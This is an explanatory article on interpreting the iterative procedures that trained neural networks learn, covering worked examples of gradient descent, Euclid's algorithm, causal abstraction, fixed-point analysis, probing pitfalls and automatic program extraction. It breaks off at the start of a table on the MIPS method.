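# Interpreting learned iterative procedures in neural networks: when a trained model's internal steps match no known algorithm

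## What is a learned iterative procedure?

A learned iterative procedure is a computation that a trained neural network carries out in repeated steps, each of which revises an intermediate result on the way to an answer. People devised the steps of long division and of the usual methods for solving large systems of equations. A neural network instead acquires its steps through training, an automatic process that adjusts the network until its answers are good. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out afterwards what the network computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's subject as "neural algorithms", in which the network takes in data and transforms its internal numbers through a series of steps until it produces an output.

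A trained network's learned procedure is the computation it carries out, whether or not anyone can describe it. A recovered algorithm is researchers' explicit description of that procedure, and it can be wrong or incomplete. A known algorithm is a method already in the literature, such as gradient descent (worked through below) or breadth-first search, which explores a network of links outward from a starting point.

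### Weights, layers and hidden states

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers that encodes, for example, a sentence, a road map or a half-filled puzzle. Each layer of the network multiplies its input list by a table of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list is the input to the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could do no more than a single multiplication.

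The hidden state is the list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. If h(t) stands for the hidden state after t steps and x for the input, the general form of an iterative procedure is

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x)

where F is the update rule, the function that turns the present state and the input into the next state. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, use this equation for a family of puzzle-solving networks and add what it needs at either end: a starting state h(0), which may be random, and a decoder that turns the last state into an answer. The weights sit inside F and stay the same once training is over, while the state changes at every step. A state that the update rule leaves unchanged, so that F(h, x) = h, is a fixed point. A procedure that reaches one has stopped, in the sense that further steps make no difference.

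### Three steps by hand

Gradient descent is a known algorithm for finding where a function takes its smallest value. It measures the slope at the current position and moves a little way downhill, then does the same again from the new position. Take f(x) = (x − 3)², which is smallest at x = 3. (The letter x here is the number under revision, so it plays the part of the hidden state h. The part of the input falls to the constant 3, which defines the problem.) The slope at x is 2(x − 3), and with a step size of 0.25 the update rule is

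new x = x − 0.25 · 2(x − 3)

Starting from x = 0, the first three steps go as follows.

| Step | x before | Slope | Change in x | x after | f(x) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −6 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −3 | +0.75 | 2.25 | 0.5625 |
| 3 | 2.25 | −1.5 | +0.375 | 2.625 | 0.1406 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to 3, so after ten steps the error is about 0.003. This steady approach is called convergence. The slope at x = 3 is zero, so the rule leaves x unchanged there, which makes x = 3 the fixed point.

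Small changes to the rule greatly alter the path. With a step size of 0.5, the first step lands exactly on 3. With a step size of 1, the value alternates between 0 and 6 forever. With 1.25, it goes to 7.5, then to −3.75, and keeps moving further from 3. The rules with step sizes 0.25 and 0.5 therefore give the same answer, to any desired accuracy, but reach it by different paths.

The constant 3 also enters the calculation at every step. A rule without it could not reach 3 from an arbitrary starting point. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) use this feature of gradient descent to justify feeding the encoded input into their language model's update rule at every iteration. They argue that if the input entered only at the start, the outcome would depend only on where the process began.

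### Where the steps occur in networks

The oldest case is the recurrent network, which takes in a sequence one item at a time and applies the same update rule to each. Its equation is h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t)), where h(t) is the network's state and the input x(t) changes as the sequence goes on. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) treats such a network as a dynamical system, a rule for how a state changes over time, and searches for its fixed points, the states that would stay the same if there were no input. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of neural computation, recurrent networks trained on the same task can differ widely in their weights and still share the same arrangement of fixed points. Two networks with very different weights may therefore have the same procedure at a suitable level of description.

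Message-passing graph networks work on things joined by links, such as atoms in a molecule or towns on a map. Here every node has a hidden state of its own. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave the general scheme. In each step a node v gathers a message from every neighbour w, adds the messages up, and revises its state:

m_v(t+1) = Σ_w M(h_v(t), h_w(t), e_vw)

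h_v(t+1) = U(h_v(t), m_v(t+1))

The term e_vw describes the link between the two nodes, and training determines both M and U. The functions can differ between steps, although Gilmer and colleagues used the same weights at every step in their experiments. After t steps, a node can have received information only from nodes up to t links away.

Some known algorithms have almost the same structure as message passing. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) compares message passing with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a textbook method for finding the shortest distance from a source to every other node. In each round, a node v replaces its estimate with the smallest value of d_u + w_uv over its neighbours u, where d_u is the neighbour's own estimate and w_uv is the length of the link. If one neighbour has an estimate of 4 and is 5 away, and another has an estimate of 7 and is 1 away, the candidates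 are 9 and 8, so the new estimate is 8. If a network takes the minimum of its messages, instead of the sum that Gilmer and colleagues use, it only has to learn a simple addition. Researchers call this kind of fit algorithmic alignment. It makes a known algorithm easy for the network to represent, but it doesn't show that a given trained network uses that algorithm.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, divide their input into tokens, which in text are words or fragments of words, and keep a list of numbers for each token. Every layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a proportion for every token available to it, then mixes information from those tokens in those proportions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that which tokens a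 layer draws on is separable from what it takes from them. The second part, a small feed-forward network, processes each token's numbers separately.

Both parts add their output to the existing numbers and do not overwrite them. This is the residual connection, and it gives a layer the form

h(l+1) = h(l) + F_l(h(l))

where l counts layers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) spells out, the final state is then the encoded input plus the sum of all the layers' contributions. Gradient descent has the same outward form, old value plus correction. The subscript on F_l marks the difference: each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights and so its own update rule.

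A looped transformer removes that difference by applying the same block of layers, with the same weights, several times in a row. Models differ in how much of the network they loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares two language models, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro sends the hidden state through its entire stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn, built by Geiping and colleagues, repeats only a core of four layers, between two opening and two closing layers that run once. With 32 repetitions, Huginn's eight distinct layers are applied as 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Both are much larger than toy models. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports training the Ouro models, of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens.

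On some problems, repetition greatly improves accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained networks on very hard Sudoku puzzles. A conventional network with 64 separate layers solved 2.6 per cent of them, while their network with shared weights solved 99.8 per cent. The higher figure also relies on running the network from many random starting states and selecting among the results, but earlier shared-weight models in the same comparison solved between 55 and 85 per cent without this method.

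The layers of an ordinary transformer may also act as steps of one procedure, though this is less obvious. The idea comes from work on image-recognition networks with residual connections. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) argued that these connections by themselves push layers towards refinement. When a layer adds a small correction F(h) to its input h, the error L after the layer is approximately L(h) + F(h) · ∇L(h), where ∇L(h) is the direction in which the error rises fastest. Training lowers the error, so it favours corrections that point the opposite way. In their experiments, the first few layers mostly built up new representations of the image and the higher layers refined them.

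Language models show something similar in their later layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each layer of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B changes the hidden state, and found that the change drops sharply about halfway through the network. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affects what later layers compute, but it does affect the prediction for the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers make many small, largely independent adjustments to a prediction that has already begun to form.

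The most direct test is to replace a model's different layers with one repeated layer. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, did this for a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. A single layer, trained in a loop, performed about as well as the original six with a fifth of the parameters. This shows that one update rule can be enough for the task, but not that the original six layers all used the same rule. Balef and colleagues cite experiments on language models in which removing some middle layers did little harm, while repeating a single layer severely damaged performance. This is evidence that the layers are not interchangeable, since a layer that carried out a general-purpose step should do little harm when run twice. Balef and colleagues therefore treat iterative refinement as compatible with the rival view that particular components do specialised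 jobs.

### Why nobody knows the steps in advance

Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example, a formula called the loss measures how far its output is from the desired one, and the training program changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This is gradient descent or a close variant, a known algorithm that engineers chose. It is easy to confuse with the learned procedure, which runs inside the trained network and changes only the hidden state, while the weights stay fixed.

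Sharkey and colleagues write that developers design the training process and need not understand the mechanisms that result. The loss usually depends only on the final output. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) state that such a loss does not require a looped transformer to follow any particular sequence of intermediate steps, and that sharing weights across loops does not determine the sequence either. In the example above, many steps of size 0.25 and a single step of size 0.5 both arrive at 3, so a loss based only on the answer would be the same for both.

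A network can also be trained on an algorithm's intermediate steps, but it may not learn to follow them. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) examined a standard network whose loss includes the intermediate states of insertion sort, which orders a list by moving one item at a time into its place. During training, the error on the final output fell quickly, but the error on the intermediate states hardly changed. They then applied the decoder, which normally turns the last hidden state into an answer, after every step for 64 lists of 16 numbers. After four steps, the decoded output was already fully sorted for 32 of the lists, whereas insertion sort finishes none of them before step 14. The network was evidently not following insertion sort. However, the training curves cover only 1,000 updates, and longer training might have brought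 the network closer to the prescribed steps.

Networks do not always need to be trained on an algorithm's intermediate steps to perform well. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) trained networks on textbook problems using only inputs and correct outputs. These networks were competitive with ones trained on the intermediate steps, and they set a new record on sorting.

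Engineers can also build the steps in. *Learned iterative networks* (Hauptmann and Öktem, 2026) surveys networks for reconstructing images, for example from medical scans, whose designers start with a known iterative method and let training fill in parts of it. The overall form of each step is then known beforehand, even if the learned parts are not. A general-purpose network isn't built from a known method, so researchers have to examine the trained network itself. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a chosen quantity, such as a node's current distance estimate, from the hidden state. In ablation, they remove or zero part of the network's state or weights to see what changes. In activation patching, they replace part of the hidden state on one input with the state from another. For example, they can insert part of the state from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into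 a run on "the capital of France is" and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome.

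## What does it mean for a network to match a known algorithm, or to match none?

After probing or patching a trained network, researchers usually compare its learned procedure with known algorithms. The two may match in one respect but not another. A network may give the same answers as a known algorithm but compute different intermediate results. Even two machines that compute all the same intermediate results may be built from entirely different parts.

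### Three levels of matching

The neuroscientist David Marr separated these levels in his book *Vision* (1982), using the example of a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why. It adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, which is that the order of the goods doesn't change the total and buying nothing costs nothing. The middle level is how it adds, which includes a representation, such as decimal digits, and an algorithm, such as starting from the rightmost column and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, such as wheels or circuits. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be using the same algorithm as the cash register on very different hardware.

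For a neural network, the top level is the relation between inputs and outputs, the middle level is the sequence of hidden states, and the bottom level is the particular weights and layers, together with the chips that run them. Someone who reports that a network carries out breadth-first search normally means a match at the middle level. But the hidden state does not list the places visited, so the comparison needs a rule for translating the network's numbers into the algorithm's variables.

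Outputs alone do not settle what happens at the middle level. Here are two ways of adding up the same list.

| Round | Running total | Pairwise addition |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 1, 3, 2 | 4, 1, 3, 2 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 2 | 5, 5 |
| 2 | 8, 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | |

Keeping a running total and adding in pairs both give the right sum for every list of whole numbers. For a list of 1,024 numbers, the running total takes 1,023 rounds, while pairwise addition takes 10 because all the additions within a round can happen at once. A twelve-layer network that did one round per layer could finish only the pairwise method on this list.

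Two algorithms for the same task can also give different outputs when conditions are hard enough. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways at the limits of their performance. Suppose a machine keeps only two significant digits, and so rounds 104 to 100 and 108 to 110. If it adds the list 100, 4, 4, 4 one number at a time, the total never gets past 100, because each 4 is lost in the rounding. If it adds in pairs, it gets 100 and 8, then 110, which is the true total of 112 to two digits. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio used evidence from human perception to reject their own first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, but kept their theory of what the brain computes. Unusual inputs can rule out an algorithm in this way, while agreement on ordinary inputs rules out very few.

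Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, demonstrated the point on networks whose algorithms they knew in advance. They hand-coded, as transformers, six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two detect duplicates by counting. From each procedure they generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, yet the six procedures could be told apart by the networks' hidden states.

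Sun and Toneva scored pairs of networks from 0 to 1, where a high score means that the two procedures can't be distinguished from the networks' hidden states, even after allowing for linear changes of coordinates. Networks with the same procedure scored high. Different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 against each other, and sorting against counting averaged 0.01, which suggests that similarity between procedures is a matter of degree. The results for trained networks were less clear. On a task of completing a sentence with the right name, Sun and Toneva compared two families of language models that earlier researchers had found to work differently. Pairs within each family averaged 0.73 and 0.92, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. A few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

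### Why "the same algorithm" has no agreed definition

Whether a network matches an algorithm at the middle level depends on how much of their intermediate work has to agree. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no satisfactory definition exists.

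One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. People today usually divide the larger by the smaller and keep the remainder. Another variant keeps the distance from the larger number to the nearest multiple of the smaller. For 28 and 10, it keeps 2, because the nearest multiple of 10 is 30, while ordinary division leaves 8.

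| Version | Pairs of numbers on the way | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | (28, 10), (18, 10), (10, 8), (8, 2), (6, 2), (4, 2), (2, 2) | 2 |
| Division | (28, 10), (10, 8), (8, 2) | 2 |
| Nearest multiple | (28, 10), (10, 2) | 2 |

Mathematicians call all three versions the Euclidean algorithm. But the division and nearest-multiple versions share no pairs after the starting one, so a test that required identical intermediate states would treat them as different algorithms. There are also reasons to distinguish the versions, since the subtraction version is slower and a child who has not learned division can carry it out. Blass and colleagues think competent people can reasonably disagree about whether the versions are the same algorithm.

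Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on the purpose. A programmer with a small device may treat them as different because one needs much more memory, while a mathematician who wants to use their underlying idea in a proof may treat them as the same.

Even when one person judges for one purpose, A may count as the same algorithm as B, and B as the same as C, without A counting as the same as C. Blass and colleagues illustrate this with a method for putting exam papers in alphabetical order. The examiner divides the papers into small stacks, sorts each stack by insertion sort, and then merges the sorted stacks in pairs until one remains. If each stack holds one paper, this is mergesort, which works entirely by merging, and if a single stack holds all the papers, it is insertion sort. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to produce a new algorithm, yet enough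 slight increases turn mergesort into insertion sort, which is quite different.

Other researchers have tried to make the notion precise by settling some of these choices. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of the steps in a computation. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, measures the distance between two programs instead of asking whether they are the same. A chain of rewriting rules turns one program into the other, and each rule must preserve what every possible program computes. The distance is the lowest complexity that the most complex rule in such a chain can have. Doubrovinski also proves that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no computer program can estimate this distance even roughly, so it cannot serve as a practical test. Sun and Toneva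 found that a definition of "algorithm" independent of any level of detail has pathological consequences, and they compare networks only relative to a chosen level. Anyone who claims that a network matches an algorithm also has to choose a level of detail.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the usual formal test of a match. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In the network the variables are the numbers in its layers, and in the algorithm they are the intermediate results. An intervention overrides a variable's rule, most simply by fixing its value. To propose a match, researchers assign a group of network variables to each variable of the algorithm, along with a function that translates the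 values of the group. They may leave some network variables unassigned. The algorithm H is then an abstraction of the network L if

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here τ translates states and ω translates interventions. In words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

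Suppose a network's hidden state is a single number h, and its update rule is new h = h/2 + 2. Starting from 10, the state goes to 7, 5.5 and 4.75. The translation x = 5 − h/2 turns this sequence into 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, the same values as in the earlier worked example of gradient descent with step size 0.25. If we overwrite the hidden state with 8, which translates to x = 1, the network's next state is 6, which translates to x = 2. Gradient descent also moves from 1 to 2. The two agree for every value of h.

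The interventions matter because a probe can read a quantity from the hidden state that the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. For the input triangle–triangle, triangle–square, the right answer is "false". The experimenter then runs the network on square–triangle, triangle–triangle, and copies the part of its state that supposedly holds the result for the first pair into the original run. If the network follows the algorithm, its output should change to "true", because neither pair now counts as matching. This is the activation patching described earlier, here called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps on which the network and the algorithm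 give the same output, and it is a common measure of how good an imperfect match is.

A network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for this task passes every swap. When they trained a network instead, the algorithm was not apparent from its weights, and the two results were not stored in separate groups of neurons. They found the match only after rotating the coordinates of the hidden state. In their smallest example, two neurons store two yes-or-no inputs along axes rotated by 20 degrees. Neither neuron alone represents either input, but rotating the axes back recovers both.

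How much a match means depends on how much detail the algorithm's description keeps. Bubble sort repeatedly passes through a list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. A description of it can include every comparison, only the list after each pass, or only the unsorted list and the sorted result. Geiger and colleagues show that each coarser description is a legitimate abstraction of the finer one. At the coarsest level, every network that sorts correctly matches bubble sort.

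A match also means less if researchers accept very elaborate translations. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) consider a circuit for the same task with two internal variables, one for whether the first pair matches and another that already holds the final answer. The circuit never checks the second pair separately, but that pair matches exactly when the two variables agree, so a suitable translation makes the circuit an implementation of the obvious algorithm. Many people would resist that conclusion. With no limit on translations, the test becomes empty, because Sutter and colleagues proved that nearly any network that solves a task would then count as running any algorithm for it. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept such cases as implementation in a minimal sense but deny that they explain much. They think a good explanation is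 compact and helps predict what the network will do on new inputs.

Rotations and other linear translations have often met that standard, but they do not always suffice. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the symbols in a clearly non-linear form. Failing to find a linear match is therefore weak evidence that no match exists.

### Four things "no match" can mean

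A network that appears to match no known algorithm may be running a known method in unfamiliar form. For example, the rule new h = h/2 + 2 does not look like gradient descent until one finds the translation. The best evidence of this is a simple translation, chosen on one set of inputs, under which interventions on fresh inputs agree with the known method. Another approach, suggested by Sun and Toneva's comparison, is to build networks that run the candidate algorithms and compare their hidden states with the trained network's. Some cases will remain as debatable as the versions of Euclid's algorithm, perhaps including the Clock and Pizza procedures for modular addition.

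The network may also combine known parts in a new way, as the examiner's method combines insertion sort with merging. In that case, a known algorithm should pass the intervention tests within each part of the computation, but none should pass for the whole. Researchers also need to test the handover between parts by replacing one part's result with a different valid result and checking that the next part carries on from the replacement. An unfamiliar combination isn't necessarily new. Blass and colleagues mention that the usual implementation of quicksort, another standard sorting method, leaves small groups unsorted and finishes with insertion sort.

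Claiming that a network uses a method nobody has recorded before requires the most evidence. Researchers first need a description of the method that is short enough to write as a program, reproduces the network's intermediate states, and predicts the effects of interventions, preferably on problems larger than those in training. They then have to show that known methods fail to match the network at the same level of detail. A difference from known methods in how the number of steps grows with problem size would be stronger evidence than strange-looking hidden states, because a change of coordinates can make any method's states look strange.

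Finally, the network may have no compact method to find. It could add numbers below 100 by storing all 10,000 sums, or by using many rules that each cover a few cases, without anything like carrying. Signs of this include a description that keeps growing as researchers examine more inputs, errors in only a narrow group of answers when one component is removed, and a collapse in accuracy outside the range of the training examples. The collapse in accuracy is ambiguous, since a network that does carry may fail on longer numbers simply because it runs out of layers. Geiger and colleagues point to suggestive evidence that general methods gradually replace memorised answers during training, so a network may contain some of each. Researchers may also have found no compact description because they haven't looked in the right way.

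Whether a method counts as "known" depends on who searched, and in which literature. Interpretability researchers have had this problem with their own techniques. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) reports that specialists in language processing initially criticised mechanistic interpretability for "rediscovering" methods they already used. Much of the relevant work had appeared on blogs and forums that research databases do not list. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for "mechanistic interpretability", they got many papers unrelated to neural networks, and when they added "neural networks", they missed relevant papers that used other terms. Algorithms are at least as hard to search for, because different fields name them differently. For example, specialists in image reconstruction use the name "Landweber iteration" for gradient descent with a fixed step size, applied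 to fitting a linear model by least squares. Someone who knew only one name could easily mistake the other field's method for a new one.

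## How is an algorithm recovered from weights and activations?

Researchers try to recover an algorithm from a network's trained weights and its activations, the hidden states produced when the network runs on chosen inputs. Some methods work on almost any recurrent network but yield only a map of how the hidden state changes. Others yield a working program, but so far only from small networks, and one of these methods requires a specially designed network.

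### Fixed-point analysis

The hidden state of a network with a thousand neurons moves through a thousand-dimensional space, which nobody can inspect directly. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) proposed searching that space for points where the state stops or nearly stops. Near these points the update rule is approximately linear, and mathematicians can fully analyze a linear rule.

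The analysis starts from the update rule F and a sample of hidden states recorded while the network does its task. The researcher holds the input x constant, often at zero, and defines

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

which is half the squared distance that the state h moves in one step. An optimisation program then adjusts h, leaving the weights alone, to make q as small as possible. It does this many times from different recorded states. Where q reaches zero, h is a fixed point, and where q is merely small, h is a slow point. (Sussillo and Barak wrote q for networks that run in continuous time. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) uses a step-by-step version like this one, differing only in a constant factor.)

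At each point the researcher computes the Jacobian, a table of how much a slight change in each number in the current state changes each number in the next. The eigenvalues of this table are the factors by which small displacements in particular directions grow or shrink per step. If every factor is smaller than 1 in size, nearby states move towards the point, which is then called an attractor. If some factors are larger than 1 and others smaller, the point is a saddle, which states approach from some directions and leave in others.

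Sussillo and Barak give an example in which the state is just two numbers, a and b. With time cut into steps of half a unit, the update rule is

new a = a + 0.5 (1 − a²) b

new b = 0.25 a + 0.5 b

| Fixed point (a, b) | Jacobian, row by row | Eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 0.5 / 0.25, 0.5 | 1.18 and 0.32 | saddle |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5, 0 / 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | attractor |
| (−1, −0.5) | 0.5, 0 / 0.25, 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | attractor |

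From (0.3, −0.2), the rule moves the state to (0.209, −0.025), then to (0.197, 0.040), and eventually to the attractor at (1, 0.5). Minimising q from the same start leads to the saddle at (0, 0) instead. Running the rule forwards would almost never reveal the saddle, because nearly every state near it eventually moves away. It lies on the border between the states that end at one attractor and those that end at the other, which explains how the rule can store one bit.

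The same analysis worked on a trained network of 1,000 neurons that had to remember three bits, each set by brief pulses on its own input line. From 600 recorded states, Sussillo and Barak found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single direction of escape, and the other two had four such directions and no obvious function. To check that the saddles mattered, they applied pulses of increasing strength. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, and a full-strength pulse moved it to the attractor for the next memory.

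Slow points can be as useful as fixed points. Another network had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it had to store two arbitrary numbers. It had only two true fixed points, but also a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where the state drifted too slowly to matter during a trial. Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a set of linear rules, one for each of 2,000 slow points. These rules stored a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067 and shifted the previous pulse to its new place with an error of 0.074.

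The search can miss fixed points because q has many local minima, and it finds only the points that exist for the chosen input. In a network that Sussillo and Barak trained to produce sine waves, each of the 51 inputs had its own fixed point. This dependence on the input matters less for a looped transformer, whose input stays the same throughout a run. The time a looped transformer's state takes to settle is also a useful measurement.

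A theorem guarantees that the linear approximation is qualitatively right near a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. A network needs eigenvalues very close to 1 to hold an arbitrary number in memory. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) acknowledges this gap in the theory and reports that it has caused no major trouble in practice.

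The more serious shortcoming is that somebody still has to recognise an algorithm in the map of fixed points that the analysis produces. Eight attractors joined by saddles are easy to read as three bits when the task is to remember three bits. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the technique would help with harder ones. Researchers have since applied it to learned optimisers, which are networks trained to do the work of gradient descent. The technique is still in use. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) searches for fixed points in the same way and accepts only those with q below 10⁻¹⁰.

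### Simplifying the weights

If a network is simple enough, its weights can be turned directly into a formula. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, did this with a transformer trained to fill in the missing corner of a table of numbers. Of the table's four blocks, A, B and C are visible, and D, the missing corner, starts at zero. The transformer has no feed-forward networks, and its attention lacks the usual nonlinear step.

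They first pruned each layer from eight attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention operation, to one. This hardly changed the error. Next they multiplied together weight matrices that only act as a pair. Many different pairs have the same product, so this removed arbitrary detail in the individual matrices. It left two 20-by-20 matrices per layer. They set small entries to zero, grouped the rest into clusters, and replaced each entry with its cluster's value. After each simplification, they checked that the transformer still performed as well.

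What remained was nearly empty. The first table had a single value, α, on 18 of its 20 diagonal entries. The second had a value β on the same 18 entries and γ on the other two. So 800 numbers per layer had become three, and it was possible to multiply out the algebra of a whole layer by hand:

A changes by αβ · A Aᵀ A

B changes by αβ · B Aᵀ A

C changes by αγ · A Aᵀ C

D changes by αγ · B Aᵀ C

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. If each block were a single number, the layer would add αγ·a·b·c to d. Lutz and colleagues then ran these formulas alongside the transformer and compared the states after every layer. The mean squared difference per entry stayed below 0.0006. The formulas are an iterative solver related to a classical method for inverting matrices.

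Multiplying out the algebra worked because this transformer uses almost nothing but multiplication and addition. An ordinary transformer applies nonlinear functions in every layer, so the products no longer simplify to a few terms. Weights can also be meaningful without rounding to simple values. When Lutz and colleagues narrowed the attention so that it had to compress its input, an 18-by-18 block of each table looked like noise. They had to test its statistical properties to find that it behaved like a random projection, a standard way to reduce the size of data with little computation. Someone unfamiliar with random projections could easily have concluded that the network had no compact method.

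### Probing, then intervening

In nonlinear networks, researchers usually have to recover the algorithm one variable at a time. They guess that the network computes some quantity, such as a running total, and train a probe to read it from the hidden states. The probe gives a direction in the space of hidden states along which the quantity seems to vary. They then ablate or patch the state along that direction and check whether the output changes as the guess predicts. If it does, they have found one variable of the algorithm and its location in the network.

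Many studies have stopped at probing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that probing alone does not generally count as mechanistic interpretability, because later layers may not use the information the probe reads. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that an accurate probe can be badly misleading. They probed the hidden state of Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, for a person's year of birth, using 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. They then swapped the component along the probe's direction between two people and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. Both columns below give mean squared errors, the first with birth years rescaled to a variance of 1 and the second in decades.

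| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error in decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least-squares probe | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Probe with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the swaps themselves | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The ordinary probe predicted the year most accurately, but swapping along its direction achieved no more than leaving the model alone, because least squares can give large weights to directions that barely vary. In each independent direction of the hidden state, the probe's weight is the direction's covariance with the target divided by its variance. If one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the year of birth, its weight is 0.5. If another has a variance of only 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001, its weight is 10, so it dominates the probe. The penalty in effect adds a constant to every variance. With a constant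 of 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1.

Testing the probe on fresh data may not expose the problem. Emneby and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small transformer using every possible input of up to eight symbols, which eliminated sampling error. Once again, the ordinary probe read the quantity almost perfectly but failed to control the output. They recommend choosing the size of the penalty by how well the interventions work. On Llama-2-7B, however, even the best direction only halved the error, so a single direction captures only part of what the model does with a year of birth.

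Probes can also fail in the opposite way, which can lead a researcher to study the wrong layer. In transformers trained to count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes could easily read the count from the objects' tokens in the last layer, but patching those tokens there had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, but probes could barely read the count.

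The larger difficulty with unfamiliar algorithms is that researchers must choose in advance what to probe for. Someone who suspects breadth-first search can train a probe to predict each node's distance from the start node, but no one will train a probe for a quantity they haven't thought of.

### Extracting programs automatically

Program extraction is meant to avoid that guess by having a computer search for both the variables and the rules. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that converts recurrent networks into Python code. MIPS first trains networks of different sizes on a task and keeps one of the smallest that make no errors. It then changes the coordinates of the hidden state to simplify the weights, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

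MIPS next replaces the continuous hidden state with a discrete one. It collects the states that occur on the training inputs and looks for regular spacing or tight clusters. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. This turns the network into a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for every state and input. Finally, MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and writes them out as a program.

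When Michaud and colleagues trained a network to add binary numbers, its 10,000 recorded states formed four clusters, which represent two bits. The extracted program is schoolbook addition in base two, with one variable for the digit to write down and another for the carry. At each position, it takes the two input bits and the old carry. The digit is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. Because the program was ordinary code, they could prove that it correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

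The change of coordinates makes the extracted program much easier to read. For a network trained to sum the last five numbers, the program extracted without it has lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190", and nothing in it resembles a sum of five numbers. With the change, the program keeps the last five inputs in five variables and adds them, which is recognisable as a known algorithm.

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had left out every task that their networks failed to learn, so on the other 30, MIPS failed to extract an algorithm from a network that had learned the task.

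| How MIPS searched for formulas | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
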